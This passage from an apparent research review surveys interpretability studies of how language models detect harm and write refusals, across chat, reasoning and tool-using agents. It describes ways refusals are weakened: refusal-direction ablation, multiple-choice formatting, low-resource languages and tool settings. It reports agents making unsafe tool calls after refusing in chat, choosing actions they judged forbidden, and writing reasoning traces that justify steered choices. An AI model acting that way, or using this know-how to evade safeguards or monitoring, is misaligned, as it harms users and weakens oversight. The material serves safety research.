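In an invented example with two words per list, the logits before an MLP update are 1 for "I", 0 for "cannot", 2 for "Here" and 1 for "Sure", which gives a RES of 1.31 − 2.31 = −1. The update raises the logits of both refusal words by 3, so RES becomes +2 and the update's writing score is +3. The refusal words go from about a third as likely as the compliance words to about seven times as likely.

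Some updates push towards refusal on every prompt, so Weng and colleagues subtract the average writing score on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. If an MLP averages +3.0 on harmful prompts and +0.5 on harmless ones, its harm-selective writing is +2.5.

They measure all this at the answer onset, which in a chat model holds the same template token whatever the user asked. The vector there starts out the same for every prompt, so the harm-selective writing of all the updates adds up to the whole difference in refusal evidence between harmful and harmless prompts at the output. In Llama-3.1 8B, the MLPs contributed 12.3 to this difference and attention −0.05.

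### What post-training changes

Weng and colleagues compared 18 base models with their post-trained versions. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless prompt of similar structure. They trained the harm probes on 70 of these pairs and tested them on the other 30.

In all 36 models, probes detected harm more accurately from attention updates than from MLP updates, especially in early layers. Adding the early attention updates to the residual stream also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate, while adding the MLP updates made little difference.

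In chat models, the transformer's design partly guarantees this result. Only attention can move information about the request to the position where the answer begins, and an MLP at that position can only use what attention has moved there. A probe for almost any property of the request, such as its topic, would probably show the same early advantage for attention.

Nothing in the design forces MLPs to write the refusal, yet their total harm-selective writing exceeded attention's in all 18 post-trained models. Post-training increased MLP writing in all 18 pairs and attention writing in 12. It also made the writing more consistent and more specific to refusal words:

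| Measure | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| MLP writing against refusal, per unit in favour | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Attention writing against refusal, per unit in favour | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| MLP push on refusal words, relative to random words | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Attention push on refusal words, relative to random words | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| Share of MLP writing in the last quarter of the layers | 23% | 64% |

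Probes did not become systematically better at detecting harm after post-training, so the change was mainly in how strongly the models wrote refusals.

In this comparison, the chat models received their usual template but the base models did not. Weng and colleagues therefore repeated it on six pairs, giving both models in each pair the same plain text. MLP writing was still stronger after post-training in all six, though the increase ranged from 0.4 in Qwen3.5-9B to 9.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. But the share of writing in the last quarter of the layers rose in only two pairs, and in Llama-3.1 8B the layer with the strongest writing was earlier after post-training. So there is good evidence that post-training strengthens refusal writing, but how late the writing happens seems to depend on the template.

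### Restoring the later MLP updates

If attention brings in information about harm and MLPs turn it into refusal words, changing the attention updates should affect refusal mainly through later MLPs. To test this, Weng and colleagues ran a model on a harmless prompt but inserted, at a few selected layers, attention updates saved from the matching harmful prompt. They then repeated the run but reset a few later MLP updates to their values from the normal harmless run.

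The researchers had the models write full replies to 100 harmless prompts under each condition, and another model judged which replies were refusals:

| Model | Normal run | Attention from harmful prompt | Same, with later MLPs reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, resetting the MLPs removed 64, 65 and 82 percent of the change in the refusal evidence score. In Qwen3.5-9B, where the inserted attention had not changed the number of refusals, resetting them removed only 19 percent.

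As a control, the researchers reset attention updates instead of MLP updates at the same late layers in the first three models. This removed 19 percent of the effect in Gemma-4 and made the effect larger in the other two, so MLPs do seem to matter more in those layers. A second control reset a random selection of later MLPs. This removed 30 percent of the effect in Qwen3-8B, less than half as much as resetting the selected MLPs, but in Gemma-4 it removed 74 percent, almost as much as resetting the selected ones. Many MLPs can evidently pass the signal on, at least in Gemma.

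This is some of the best evidence that separate components carry out refusal in sequence. But resetting an MLP removes everything it adds, so the result doesn't show that those MLPs only produce the refusal's wording. They might also refine the harm signal or contribute to the decision to refuse.

### How much can a score for refusal words show?

The word lists are a weakness, since "I" can begin "I can help with that" as easily as "I cannot". Weng and colleagues therefore tried three other ways of choosing the words in three models. One used only "I" for refusal, and two used the words that best distinguished each model's own refusals from its answers. MLP writing exceeded attention writing in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and word list. The exception was Qwen3-8B with the longest list, where the two were nearly equal.

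A more serious problem is that late layers have to produce the next word whatever the model is doing. In 11 of those 12 combinations, the largest MLP contribution came from the very last layer, which might be true of any word the model was about to write. The comparison with random words doesn't settle this, because a model that is about to refuse should favour refusal words over random ones. A better control would be a choice unrelated to safety, such as whether to answer in English or French. If the same MLPs produced that choice, execution would be ordinary word selection rather than a mechanism specific to refusal.

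The apparent timing also depends on the method used to read the intermediate layers. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) used a tuned lens, which learns a separate translation from each layer's activations to the model's final predictions. It can therefore pick up signs of a coming refusal before the activations directly favour refusal words. In Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the first word of a refusal became gradually more likely from around layer 11, well before the final layers.

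Epifantsev and colleagues asked models questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. When told to answer the multiple-choice versions with a letter, the models almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused in open-ended form. The probability of the refusal word stayed near zero in every layer. In Llama, disabling ten attention heads that promote the answer letters raised that probability from less than 1 percent to about 5 percent and lowered the correct letter's probability from 77 percent to about 65 percent.

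A low score for refusal words can therefore mean that the model is about to give some other kind of answer, and it doesn't show which stage is responsible. Here, the multiple-choice format seems to have interfered before the model selected a word. By layer 11, activations on the multiple-choice questions were already about as far from the refusal direction as those on harmless prompts, but the correct letter didn't become likely until layers 15 to 18.

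Scores based on refusal words will also miss some safe responses. OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages partial answers, which may open just like helpful ones. English word lists are also of little use when a model refuses in Hindi or Tamil.

### Sarvam-30B and the language gap

A model that reliably refuses harmful requests in English often complies when the same requests are written in a less widely supported language. Kompella and Mahajan studied why this happens in Sarvam-30B. They translated 100 harmful prompts and 100 matched harmless ones from English into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

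Sarvam seems to represent harm in much the same way in all six languages. At layer 11, the harm directions for the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the English one. The middle layers also carry less information about which language a prompt is in. A probe identified the language 99.6 percent of the time at layer 1, 40 percent at layer 11 and 96 percent at the last layer, while guessing would give 17 percent.

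Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the language gap is not a failure to detect harm. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because two signals can point in the same direction but differ in strength. The average difference between harmful and harmless prompts had a length of 37.4 in English but only 22 to 25 in the other languages, and harm probes were about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. If Sarvam refuses only when the harm signal is strong enough, this difference could produce a language gap without any fault in the later stages. Kompella and Mahajan mention that English starts with an advantage, but they look for the main cause in the later stages.

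Kompella and Mahajan propose a cause involving Sarvam's experts. In 18 of the model's 19 layers, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) block replaces the usual MLP. Each block has 128 small networks, called experts, and the model routes each token to six of them. For every layer and language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with harm. At layer 11, English shared five to seven of its ten experts with each Indian language. In the last layer it shared at most two, about what would be expected by chance.

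So the model may use the same harm signal across languages but different experts to turn it into a refusal. This would explain how refusal can fail in one language and work in another. But the overlap is only a correlation, and Kompella and Mahajan call it a candidate mechanism. One could test it by changing which experts the model uses for Hindi requests and checking whether it then refuses as often as in English.

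### A late change that repeated steering can produce

Kompella and Mahajan also compared Sarvam's activations when it refused and when it complied. The length of the difference grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, the last layer. The difference was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction throughout. The harm direction distinguished refusals from answers only moderately well, and the gap was largest at layer 9, at 0.95 standard deviations.

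They interpret the large late difference as the model putting the refusal into words. Some of its growth may just reflect larger activations in later layers, since activations at layer 18 are unusually large in general. There is also little evidence that this difference causes refusals. Adding it to the activations produced a refusal in at most one of five trials, while adding the harm direction in earlier layers worked well.

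The harm direction restored refusals only when it was added repeatedly. After a single addition at layer 10, refusal words were about 5.5 times as likely as before at that layer, but only 1.9 times as likely at layer 14 and about a quarter as likely at the output. Adding the direction for every new token restored about 65 percent of refusals and made Sarvam refuse only 4 percent of harmless requests. Adding a random direction of the same length restored refusal on about 13 percent of the harmful requests.

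Kompella and Mahajan infer from the single-pass failure that refusal develops over the course of the reply, but the test was very hard to pass. Even without steering, the log-probability of a refusal word at the output was about −38, so the model had almost no chance of writing one next. Sarvam writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it may have been about to write something else at that point.

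### What pushes for and against refusal?

Kompella and Mahajan looked for the components that write the refusal using logit attribution and a second method, which multiplies each component's output by how sensitive the refusal score is to that output. The second method, unlike logit attribution, also estimates effects that pass through later components. In both analyses, the MoE block in layer 18 pushed towards refusal and the attention in the same layer pushed against it. Their contributions under the second method were +9.5 and −8.9, and those of all other layers were close to zero.

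They call these components the writer and the opposer. To compare ways of repairing refusal, they strengthened or weakened each one and measured how many wrongly answered harmful requests the model then refused. They also measured the cost in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text:

| Intervention in layer 18 | Requests now refused | Perplexity, relative to normal |
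|---|---|---|
| Attention at half strength | 54% | 1.09 |
| Attention at quarter strength | 37% | 1.92 |
| MoE block at double strength | 50% (six requests, poor output) | 2.16 |
| Shared expert at triple strength | 0% | 23.7 |
| Editing eight selected attention heads | 3% | 1.01 |
| Disabling four selected attention heads | 0% | 0.94 |

The shared expert processes every token. Halving attention was the only one of these interventions that restored many refusals with few side effects, and it caused the model to refuse one of 35 harmless requests. Amplifying the writer mostly damaged the text.

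Other results fit less well with the idea that attention acts as a brake on refusal. Reducing attention to a quarter of its strength restored fewer refusals than halving it, when it should have restored more. Changing the heads that seemed most responsible had no effect, so the suppression may be spread across many heads, or the attribution may have identified the wrong ones. This test was also weak, because most replies hit the length limit before the model had committed to refusing or answering.

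Kompella and Mahajan repeated part of the study on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28 percent of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7 percent in English. It also had a late MoE block pushing towards refusal and a late attention layer pushing against it, with estimated contributions of +10.2 and −10.2. Logit attribution had missed the attention layer almost completely. Weakening this layer left perplexity unchanged, but Kompella and Mahajan do not report how many refusals it restored. Strengthening the MoE block restored some refusals and raised perplexity to 1.2 times its normal level. Qwen was not reasoning before it answered, so they could not use it to check whether refusal develops over the course of a reply.

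### Does attention help or oppose refusal?

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* and *Decided Upstream, Written Late* both report that MLPs, or the MoE blocks that replace them, write refusals in late layers. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, presented at ICML in 2026, gives attention a much larger part. In that study, Siu and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the outputs of individual components in four models, looking for a small set that would reproduce the effect of removing the direction from the whole residual stream. Between 28 and 48 percent of the components before that point were enough to reproduce 88 to 101 percent of the effect.

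Across the four models, these sets contained 32 MLPs and 13 attention components, but the attention components made the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction. Individual MLPs made smaller contributions, and two in Qwen3-4B wrote against the direction.

The choice of models can't explain the disagreement, because Weng and colleagues also studied Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2 2B. A more likely explanation is that the two studies measured different things at different depths. Siu and colleagues took the refusal direction from the layer where removing it worked best, and looked only at components before that layer. In their figures, this layer falls between 13 and 19, around the middle of each model, so they left out the late MLPs that Weng and colleagues found most important. The refusal direction may also partly represent harm. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads that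 wrote most strongly to it and found that a jailbreak drew the heads' attention away from the harmful instruction and weakened their contributions. These heads apparently process the request, which is closer to detection than to execution.

Attention could therefore supply most of the harm signal by the middle layers, and MLPs in later layers could turn it into refusal words. The studies still disagree about what to call the middle stage. If the refusal direction is already a command to refuse, attention does more than recognise harm.

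Late attention may well oppose refusal in some other models too. Resetting it made refusals stronger in two of the three models that Weng and colleagues tested, and *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a small number of attention heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models. But all of these comparisons rely heavily on attribution scores, and Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faithfulness to Refusal* that researchers rarely test directly whether such scores identify the parts that matter causally. The ineffective edits to Sarvam's attention heads are a good reason to run such tests.

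### Why the first few words matter so much

Before researchers looked for the components that write refusals, they noticed how much of a refusal depends on its opening. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their base versions on harmful answers to 330 requests. At each token of an answer, they measured how differently the two models predicted the next one, using the KL divergence:

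D = Σ p(word) × log(p(word) / q(word))

Here p is the chat model's probability and q is the base model's. If the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Step" 0.1, and the base model gives the reverse, D is about 1.76. If both models make the same predictions after the opening "Step 1", D is 0. In the Llama and Gemma models that Qi and colleagues tested, D was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

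They also found that starting a base model's reply with a refusal is almost enough to make it appear safe. The base version of Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, but to only 2.1 percent when they started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. Base models have evidently learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so post-training can make a model look safe just by teaching it to begin one.

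Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training tends to take this shortcut. When a model learns from an example refusal, the push on each correct word's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If p is 0.05 for the opening word and 0.95 for a later one, the opening word gets a push 19 times as strong. Their proof assumes that later words become almost certain, but in the base models they measured, the average probability levelled off at around 0.5, so the model should still learn something from later words. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds another reason: early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive training signals from many positions.

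Developers can also train models to refuse partway through a reply. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They then tested the model on replies that already contained 40 tokens of a harmful answer. The training cut the share that continued harmfully from 57.0 to 4.5 percent and reduced general helpfulness only slightly.

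More recent methods change where in the reply training has its effect. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which still describes current safety training as shallow, has the model write an assessment of the request and then a token that states its decision. The effect of training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and their predictions on safety prompts stay different from the base model's well beyond the first tokens. However, the added reasoning would cause some of this difference even if the model had not become safer.

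A model that has started a harmful answer can also be brought back to refusing without further training. *Any-Depth Alignment* inserts the template tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. Harmful and harmless replies are much easier to tell apart at those tokens than at the last word the model wrote. So the model still seems to represent harm after it has started a harmful answer, and the inserted tokens give it another chance to begin a refusal.

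## Do the stages hold when a model reasons at length or uses tools?

An ordinary chat model normally has to decide whether to refuse before it writes its first word. A reasoning model may write thousands of words, called a reasoning trace, before it answers the user. The three stages could therefore spread out over time. The model might detect harm as it reads the request, decide while it reasons, and write the refusal at the end. Agents, which are models that can call tools such as a database search or a bank transfer, raise a different problem because they can do harm without writing anything harmful to the user.

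### How much does the reasoning trace settle?

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) studied four open reasoning models. Three learned to reason through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, learned through reinforcement learning that included practice in reasoning about safety rules.

The researchers collected 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, each model wrote five reasoning traces, and then five answers from each trace. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Suppose a prompt has two traces, and all the answers from the first score 0 while all those from the second score 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the answers but 0 within each trace, so the trace settles the outcome. The averages over all prompts were:

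| Model | Standard deviation across all answers to a prompt | Standard deviation within one trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

These averages somewhat exaggerate the influence of the trace, because a standard deviation computed from five answers tends to be lower than one computed from 25. If a model complies once in 25 answers by chance, the standard deviation is 0.20 across all of them but averages only 0.08 within traces. This bias can't explain the fifteenfold drop in GPT-OSS-20B or the results for some individual prompts. For example, when the distilled Llama model received a request for help with identity theft, three of its traces led to refusal in all ten answers and two led to compliance in all ten.

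To find where in the trace the outcome becomes settled, the researchers cut traces off after each sentence and had the model complete each shortened trace ten times. They used 32 prompts per model, chosen because the trace made a large difference. The first sentence often settled the outcome in the distilled Llama model, whereas in GPT-OSS-20B the outcome became settled gradually over the whole trace.

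They then made the distilled Llama model start its reasoning with particular sentences. On the identity theft request, its average compliance score was 0.98 when the opening treated the question as the model's own puzzle and 0.00 when it described someone else asking the question. The same two openings gave 1.00 and 0.13 in the Qwen model distilled from the same larger model. This framing is only part of the explanation, since another "own puzzle" opening scored 0.18.

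The researchers chose the openings themselves, so the openings must have influenced the outcome rather than just reflecting a decision the model had already made. But the prompts were unusual, so the experiment doesn't show that opening sentences determine most refusals.

Removing a refusal direction also worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It increased harmful compliance in all four models, but typically lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30 percent, a much larger loss than Arditi and colleagues had seen in chat models. One possible reason for the weaker effect is that the written trace carries part of the refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal in the distilled Llama model depends on both its activations and its trace. The scoring may also have understated the effect, because Yamaguchi and colleagues gave unfinished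 replies a score of 0, the same as a refusal. A model that ablation had damaged too badly to finish would therefore have looked safe.

### What changes inside the model, and when?

Weng and colleagues took their measurements at several points in the reasoning of six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Probes distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones throughout, although their accuracy dipped during the reasoning and recovered at the answer onset. The MLPs' writing of refusal words stayed weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the trace, then jumped to a median of 16.8 at the answer onset, compared with 13.9 at the same position with reasoning switched off.

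These results seem to show detection throughout the reasoning and execution at the end. However, a model in the middle of a reasoning sentence is unlikely to write a refusal or compliance word next, whatever it has decided. Also, once the model has called the request illegal in its reasoning trace, a harm probe can pick that up from the text, so it may be measuring that conclusion rather than the original detection. The measurements are good evidence of when the model starts to write its refusal, but they don't show when it decided to refuse.

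*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* tries to track the intention to refuse as a model reasons. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from ordinary answers, then applied it to every reasoning token. In several models with poor safety records, including the distilled Llama and Qwen models, the refusal score rose, levelled off and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. Models with better safety records, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop became smaller and the models refused more often.

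They conclude that the poorly aligned models intend to refuse until the last moment. But the probe may have learned to detect harm, because the refusals in its training data all answered harmful requests and the other replies came from ordinary conversations. In that case, the models may have recognised harm throughout their reasoning without ever deciding to refuse. The attention heads that lowered the score seem to affect behaviour, since disabling a small share of them brought the rate of harmful answers below 10 percent. This result would fit either interpretation, because the heads might cancel an intention to refuse or keep information about harm from reaching the answer.

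A second drop appears at the start of the reasoning trace. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three distilled DeepSeek reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. Their refusal signals were fairly similar while the models were reading a harmful prompt. At the first token they wrote, the signal fell sharply in the reasoning models but stayed high in the chat models. The comparison is not quite fair, because the chat models are starting a refusal at that token and the reasoning models are starting to reason. The reasoning models usually began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse.

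The same study found stronger evidence by intervening on the start of the reasoning trace. Making the model begin its reasoning with a single safety-related word reduced harmful answers from 37.4 to 4.5 percent in the distilled Llama model and from 49.2 to 20.1 percent in the distilled Qwen model. The start of the trace therefore has a large effect on whether the model answers harmfully, however the drop in the signal is interpreted.

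### Do these timelines conflict?

The studies seem to place the decision at four different times. Differences between models can't be the whole explanation, because three of the studies used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They did, however, measure different things:

| Source | What the researchers measured | When it changed |
|---|---|---|
| *First Token Matters* | strength of a refusal signal taken from chat models | first token of the reasoning |
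| Yamaguchi and colleagues | how much the outcome varies if the model rewrites the rest | often the first sentence, in the distilled Llama model |
| *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* | a probe's estimate that the model will refuse | last tokens of the reasoning |
| Weng and colleagues | support for refusal words | answer onset |

An outcome can become predictable long before the model has done the computation that produces it. In the distilled Llama model, an opening sentence might make certain later sentences almost inevitable, and those sentences might then weaken refusal at the end. This would also explain why cutting the reasoning short leads to more refusals. If the opening sentence fixed the decision by itself, removing the rest of the trace should make little difference. Ending the reasoning immediately after an opening that usually leads to compliance would test this.

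So the results probably don't contradict each other, but they are evidence against a single moment of decision that applies to all reasoning models. The outcome took shape much more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B than in the distilled Llama model. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models may copy the form of deliberation without all of its function. But the two models also differ in size and architecture, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from distillation.

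### Can one read the decision from the trace?

A reasoning trace is a good record of a decision only if the model makes the decision while writing the trace. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues tested this in *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), using a decision unrelated to harm, whether to call a tool. A probe predicted the choice before the model had written any reasoning, with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both test sets.

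The researchers then steered the models along a direction for calling tools. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11 and 79 percent of choices in reasoning mode, depending on the model, the test set and whether the steering was toward or away from calling a tool. Steering with a vector from an unrelated task reversed none. The models often justified the new choice in their reasoning traces. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song, but the only available tool was for setting the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it concluded in its trace that the right response was to set the volume to 100.

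This is good evidence that a model can write a trace justifying a choice that its reasoning didn't produce, but weaker evidence that models normally choose before they reason. The right choice in these tests depends largely on whether the prompt lists a suitable tool, and the probe may have detected that rather than the model's choice. The researchers also kept steering the model while it reasoned, so the reversals don't show that the choice was fixed at the start.

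A model could decide whether to refuse before it reasons or through its reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B's answers to most prompts hardly varied, which could mean that it decided before reasoning or that its reasoning reliably reached the same conclusion. Reasoning traces may also become less informative as models improve. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Such a model could presumably also decide whether to refuse without writing down why.

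### Refusing in chat but acting with tools

For agents, the first sign of trouble is that refusals in conversation often don't carry over to tool use. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models the same harmful requests in several settings, with reasoning switched off where possible. These are the refusal rates for five of them:

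| Model | Conversation | Tools visible, told to reply in prose | Told to call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

Making the tools visible was enough to reduce refusals in all eight models. Some of the gap may come from different measurement methods, because a judge model assessed the conversations, while a program checked the other settings for particular tool calls.

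The models still represented harm when they had tools. A harm direction computed from conversations distinguished harmful from harmless tool requests with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.91. But when the harm signal was equally strong, the models refused less often with tools than in conversation. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that tool use raises the threshold for refusal and leaves the detection of harm largely intact.

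That may be right, but their comparison assumes that the same reading means the same amount of harm in both settings. Tool prompts shifted the activations along random directions about as much as along the harm direction, so part of the apparent change in threshold could come from this general shift. Detection also seems to work differently with tools, since all seven models that were not mixtures of experts used partly different neurons for their harm signals in the two settings.

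In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model that had refused a request in chat made an unsafe tool call when given a matching request and tools. The rate was 52 percent for Qwen3-14B, 29 percent for Mistral-7B, 23 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, 13 percent for Gemma 3 27B and 10 percent for Command R 7B. Command R's low rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe.

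In four of the five models, activations along a refusal direction were weaker when tools were available. Restoring them to their level in chat prevented 90 percent of unsafe calls in Gemma but only 13 to 34 percent in the others. This worked mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool, and at least 80 percent of the remaining calls were unsafe. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the direction affects whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts.

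This direction probably wasn't a refusal direction in Qwen or Gemma, because ablating it in chat made them refuse more often. Command R provides a better test, because ablation cut its refusals from 68 to 33 percent. Restoring the signal in Command R prevented about a third of its unsafe calls, but the model had made only about 36 such calls.

### Is declining a tool call like writing a refusal?

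An agent can write a refusal and carry out the harmful request in the same turn. According to *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6 percent of the harmful tool calls made by seven open models came with a genuine refusal in text. To execute a refusal, an agent therefore has to avoid starting the harmful call as well as write the refusal.

Not calling a tool may depend on a different mechanism. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that an agent's prompt setup creates a strong tendency to call a tool whenever there is a task to do, and that requests asking only for analysis activate features that suppress this tendency. If models decline harmful requests in a similar way, the important step would be suppressing the default tool call, and a score based on refusal words would miss it. The study did not test harmful requests, so this is only a possibility.

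Training results suggest that written refusals and refusals to make harmful tool calls share some mechanisms in some models. *Before Retrieval Begins* fine-tuned models on 80 harmful prompts with written refusals and 80 harmless prompts with normal answers, none of which involved tools. In three cases, the training made the models less willing to make harmful calls and left the tested harmless behaviour intact. In other models it disrupted tool use. Qwen2.5-7B repeated the tokens that start a tool call, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling tools even for harmless requests. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

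### Judging an action unsafe and still preferring it

An agent may correctly say that an action is forbidden and still prefer to take it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, studied this in simulated office tasks where an action was possible but broke a stated rule, for example about consent or code review. For each scenario, they separately asked the model to judge the action by answering ALLOW or BLOCK, and to choose between the forbidden action and some alternatives. In a test set of 60 scenarios, Gemma 3 27B judged every forbidden action correctly but still preferred it. The same happened in 35 scenarios with Mistral-Small-3.2 and 16 with Qwen3-32B.

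The researchers first checked whether information about the rules was missing when the model chose an action. They trained probes on activations from the judgment task and applied them, without retraining, to activations from the action task. At the best layer for each model, the probes reached AUCs of 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral on kinds of rules they had not seen in training. Choosing the best layer inflates these figures a little, but the information was clearly still present.

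Next, they compared directions that control each response. They measured the preference for the forbidden action as

m = s(forbidden) − log Σ exp(s(alternative))

where s is the average log-probability per token of the text for an action. For each task, they computed the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activations alters the score fastest. This gave a "judgment direction" that pushes the answer towards BLOCK and an "action direction" that pushes the model away from the forbidden action. Both had the same length when the researchers added them. The table shows how far each one lowered m, along with the effect of putting the word BLOCK instead of ALLOW in the prompt:

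| Model | Judgment direction | Action direction | Written BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.003 | 0.095 | 0.132 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.002 | 0.047 | 0.099 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.000 | 0.063 | 0.152 |

The judgment direction strongly changed the stated judgment but barely affected the choice of action. The action direction affected that choice more, partly because the researchers derived it from the same score they were measuring. Its effect was still modest. A drop of 0.095 makes the forbidden action about 9 percent less favoured relative to the alternatives, which would change only close choices.

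Chen and colleagues ran a fairer test, comparing the judgment direction with a random vector. In a single sequence, the model wrote BLOCK and then chose what to do. Adding the judgment direction just before BLOCK affected the later choice no more reliably than adding a random vector. But they kept the written judgment the same in every run, which removed the most obvious way for a judgment to influence an action.

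They took pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the rules allowed the action, and swapped the models' activations just before the judgment. When they held the written judgment fixed, the swaps hardly changed the choice of action. When they let the judgment vary in Mistral, 10 of the 120 swaps flipped it between ALLOW and BLOCK. Those 10 shifted m by 0.135 on average, and the others had almost no effect. In these experiments, the judgment influenced the action mainly through the word the model wrote, much as a reasoning trace can influence a later answer.

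This is evidence against a pipeline in which one internal judgment controls both what an agent says and what it does. It is less clear that detection fails to control action, for two reasons. The judgment direction is derived from the probabilities of the words ALLOW and BLOCK, so it may mostly promote one of those words, as the refusal direction promoted "No" in Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task. The model can also use the rules in the prompt directly when it chooses an action, without using its earlier judgment. A more direct test would change how the model represents the forbidden action, then measure both the judgment and the choice.

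## Do all refusals, and all models, go through the same stages?

Most of the evidence so far concerns refusals of harmful requests. Models may also decline requests that wouldn't hurt anyone, such as sorting a list the user forgot to include or revealing the system prompt. A pipeline that starts with detecting harm can't describe these refusals. "Refusal" might cover several mechanisms, each with its own trigger, components and wording. Different models may also have learned different mechanisms for refusing the same request.

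### Cones of refusal directions

Arditi and colleagues found one direction that controls most refusals, but they did not look for others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for more in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They started with a random vector and adjusted it step by step, instead of averaging activations. They wanted adding the vector to make a model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it to stop refusals of harmful requests while leaving replies to harmless ones nearly unchanged.

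They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length 1. With two of them, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. The researchers trained the b's so that every direction in the cone would control refusal, and checked this by sampling 256 directions from each cone. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew.

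A cone doesn't by itself show that refusal has several mechanisms. Suppose a model has a single refusal direction, v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and refuses when the signal along it is above 3.5. A harmful request produces the activation (2, 2, 2, 2), which gives a signal of 4. Ablating the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) changes the activation to (0, 2, 2, 2) and the signal to 3, so the model answers. Ablating any of the other three axes has the same effect, so there are four perpendicular directions whose ablation stops refusal, even though the model has only one refusal signal.

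Perpendicular directions can also affect each other. Suppose an activation has a value of 2 along one direction and 3 along a perpendicular one. Ablating the first direction leaves the 3 unchanged at that layer. If the next layer adds the first value to the second, the second normally rises to 5, but after the ablation it stays at 3. Wollschläger and colleagues found such an interaction between the difference-of-means direction and a refusal direction perpendicular to it. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

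They therefore propose a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other at any layer. They found several refusal directions that were nearly independent, by this test, of one another and of the difference-of-means direction. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together stopped more refusals, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-of-means direction alone. This is hard to explain if the difference-of-means direction carries the only refusal signal.

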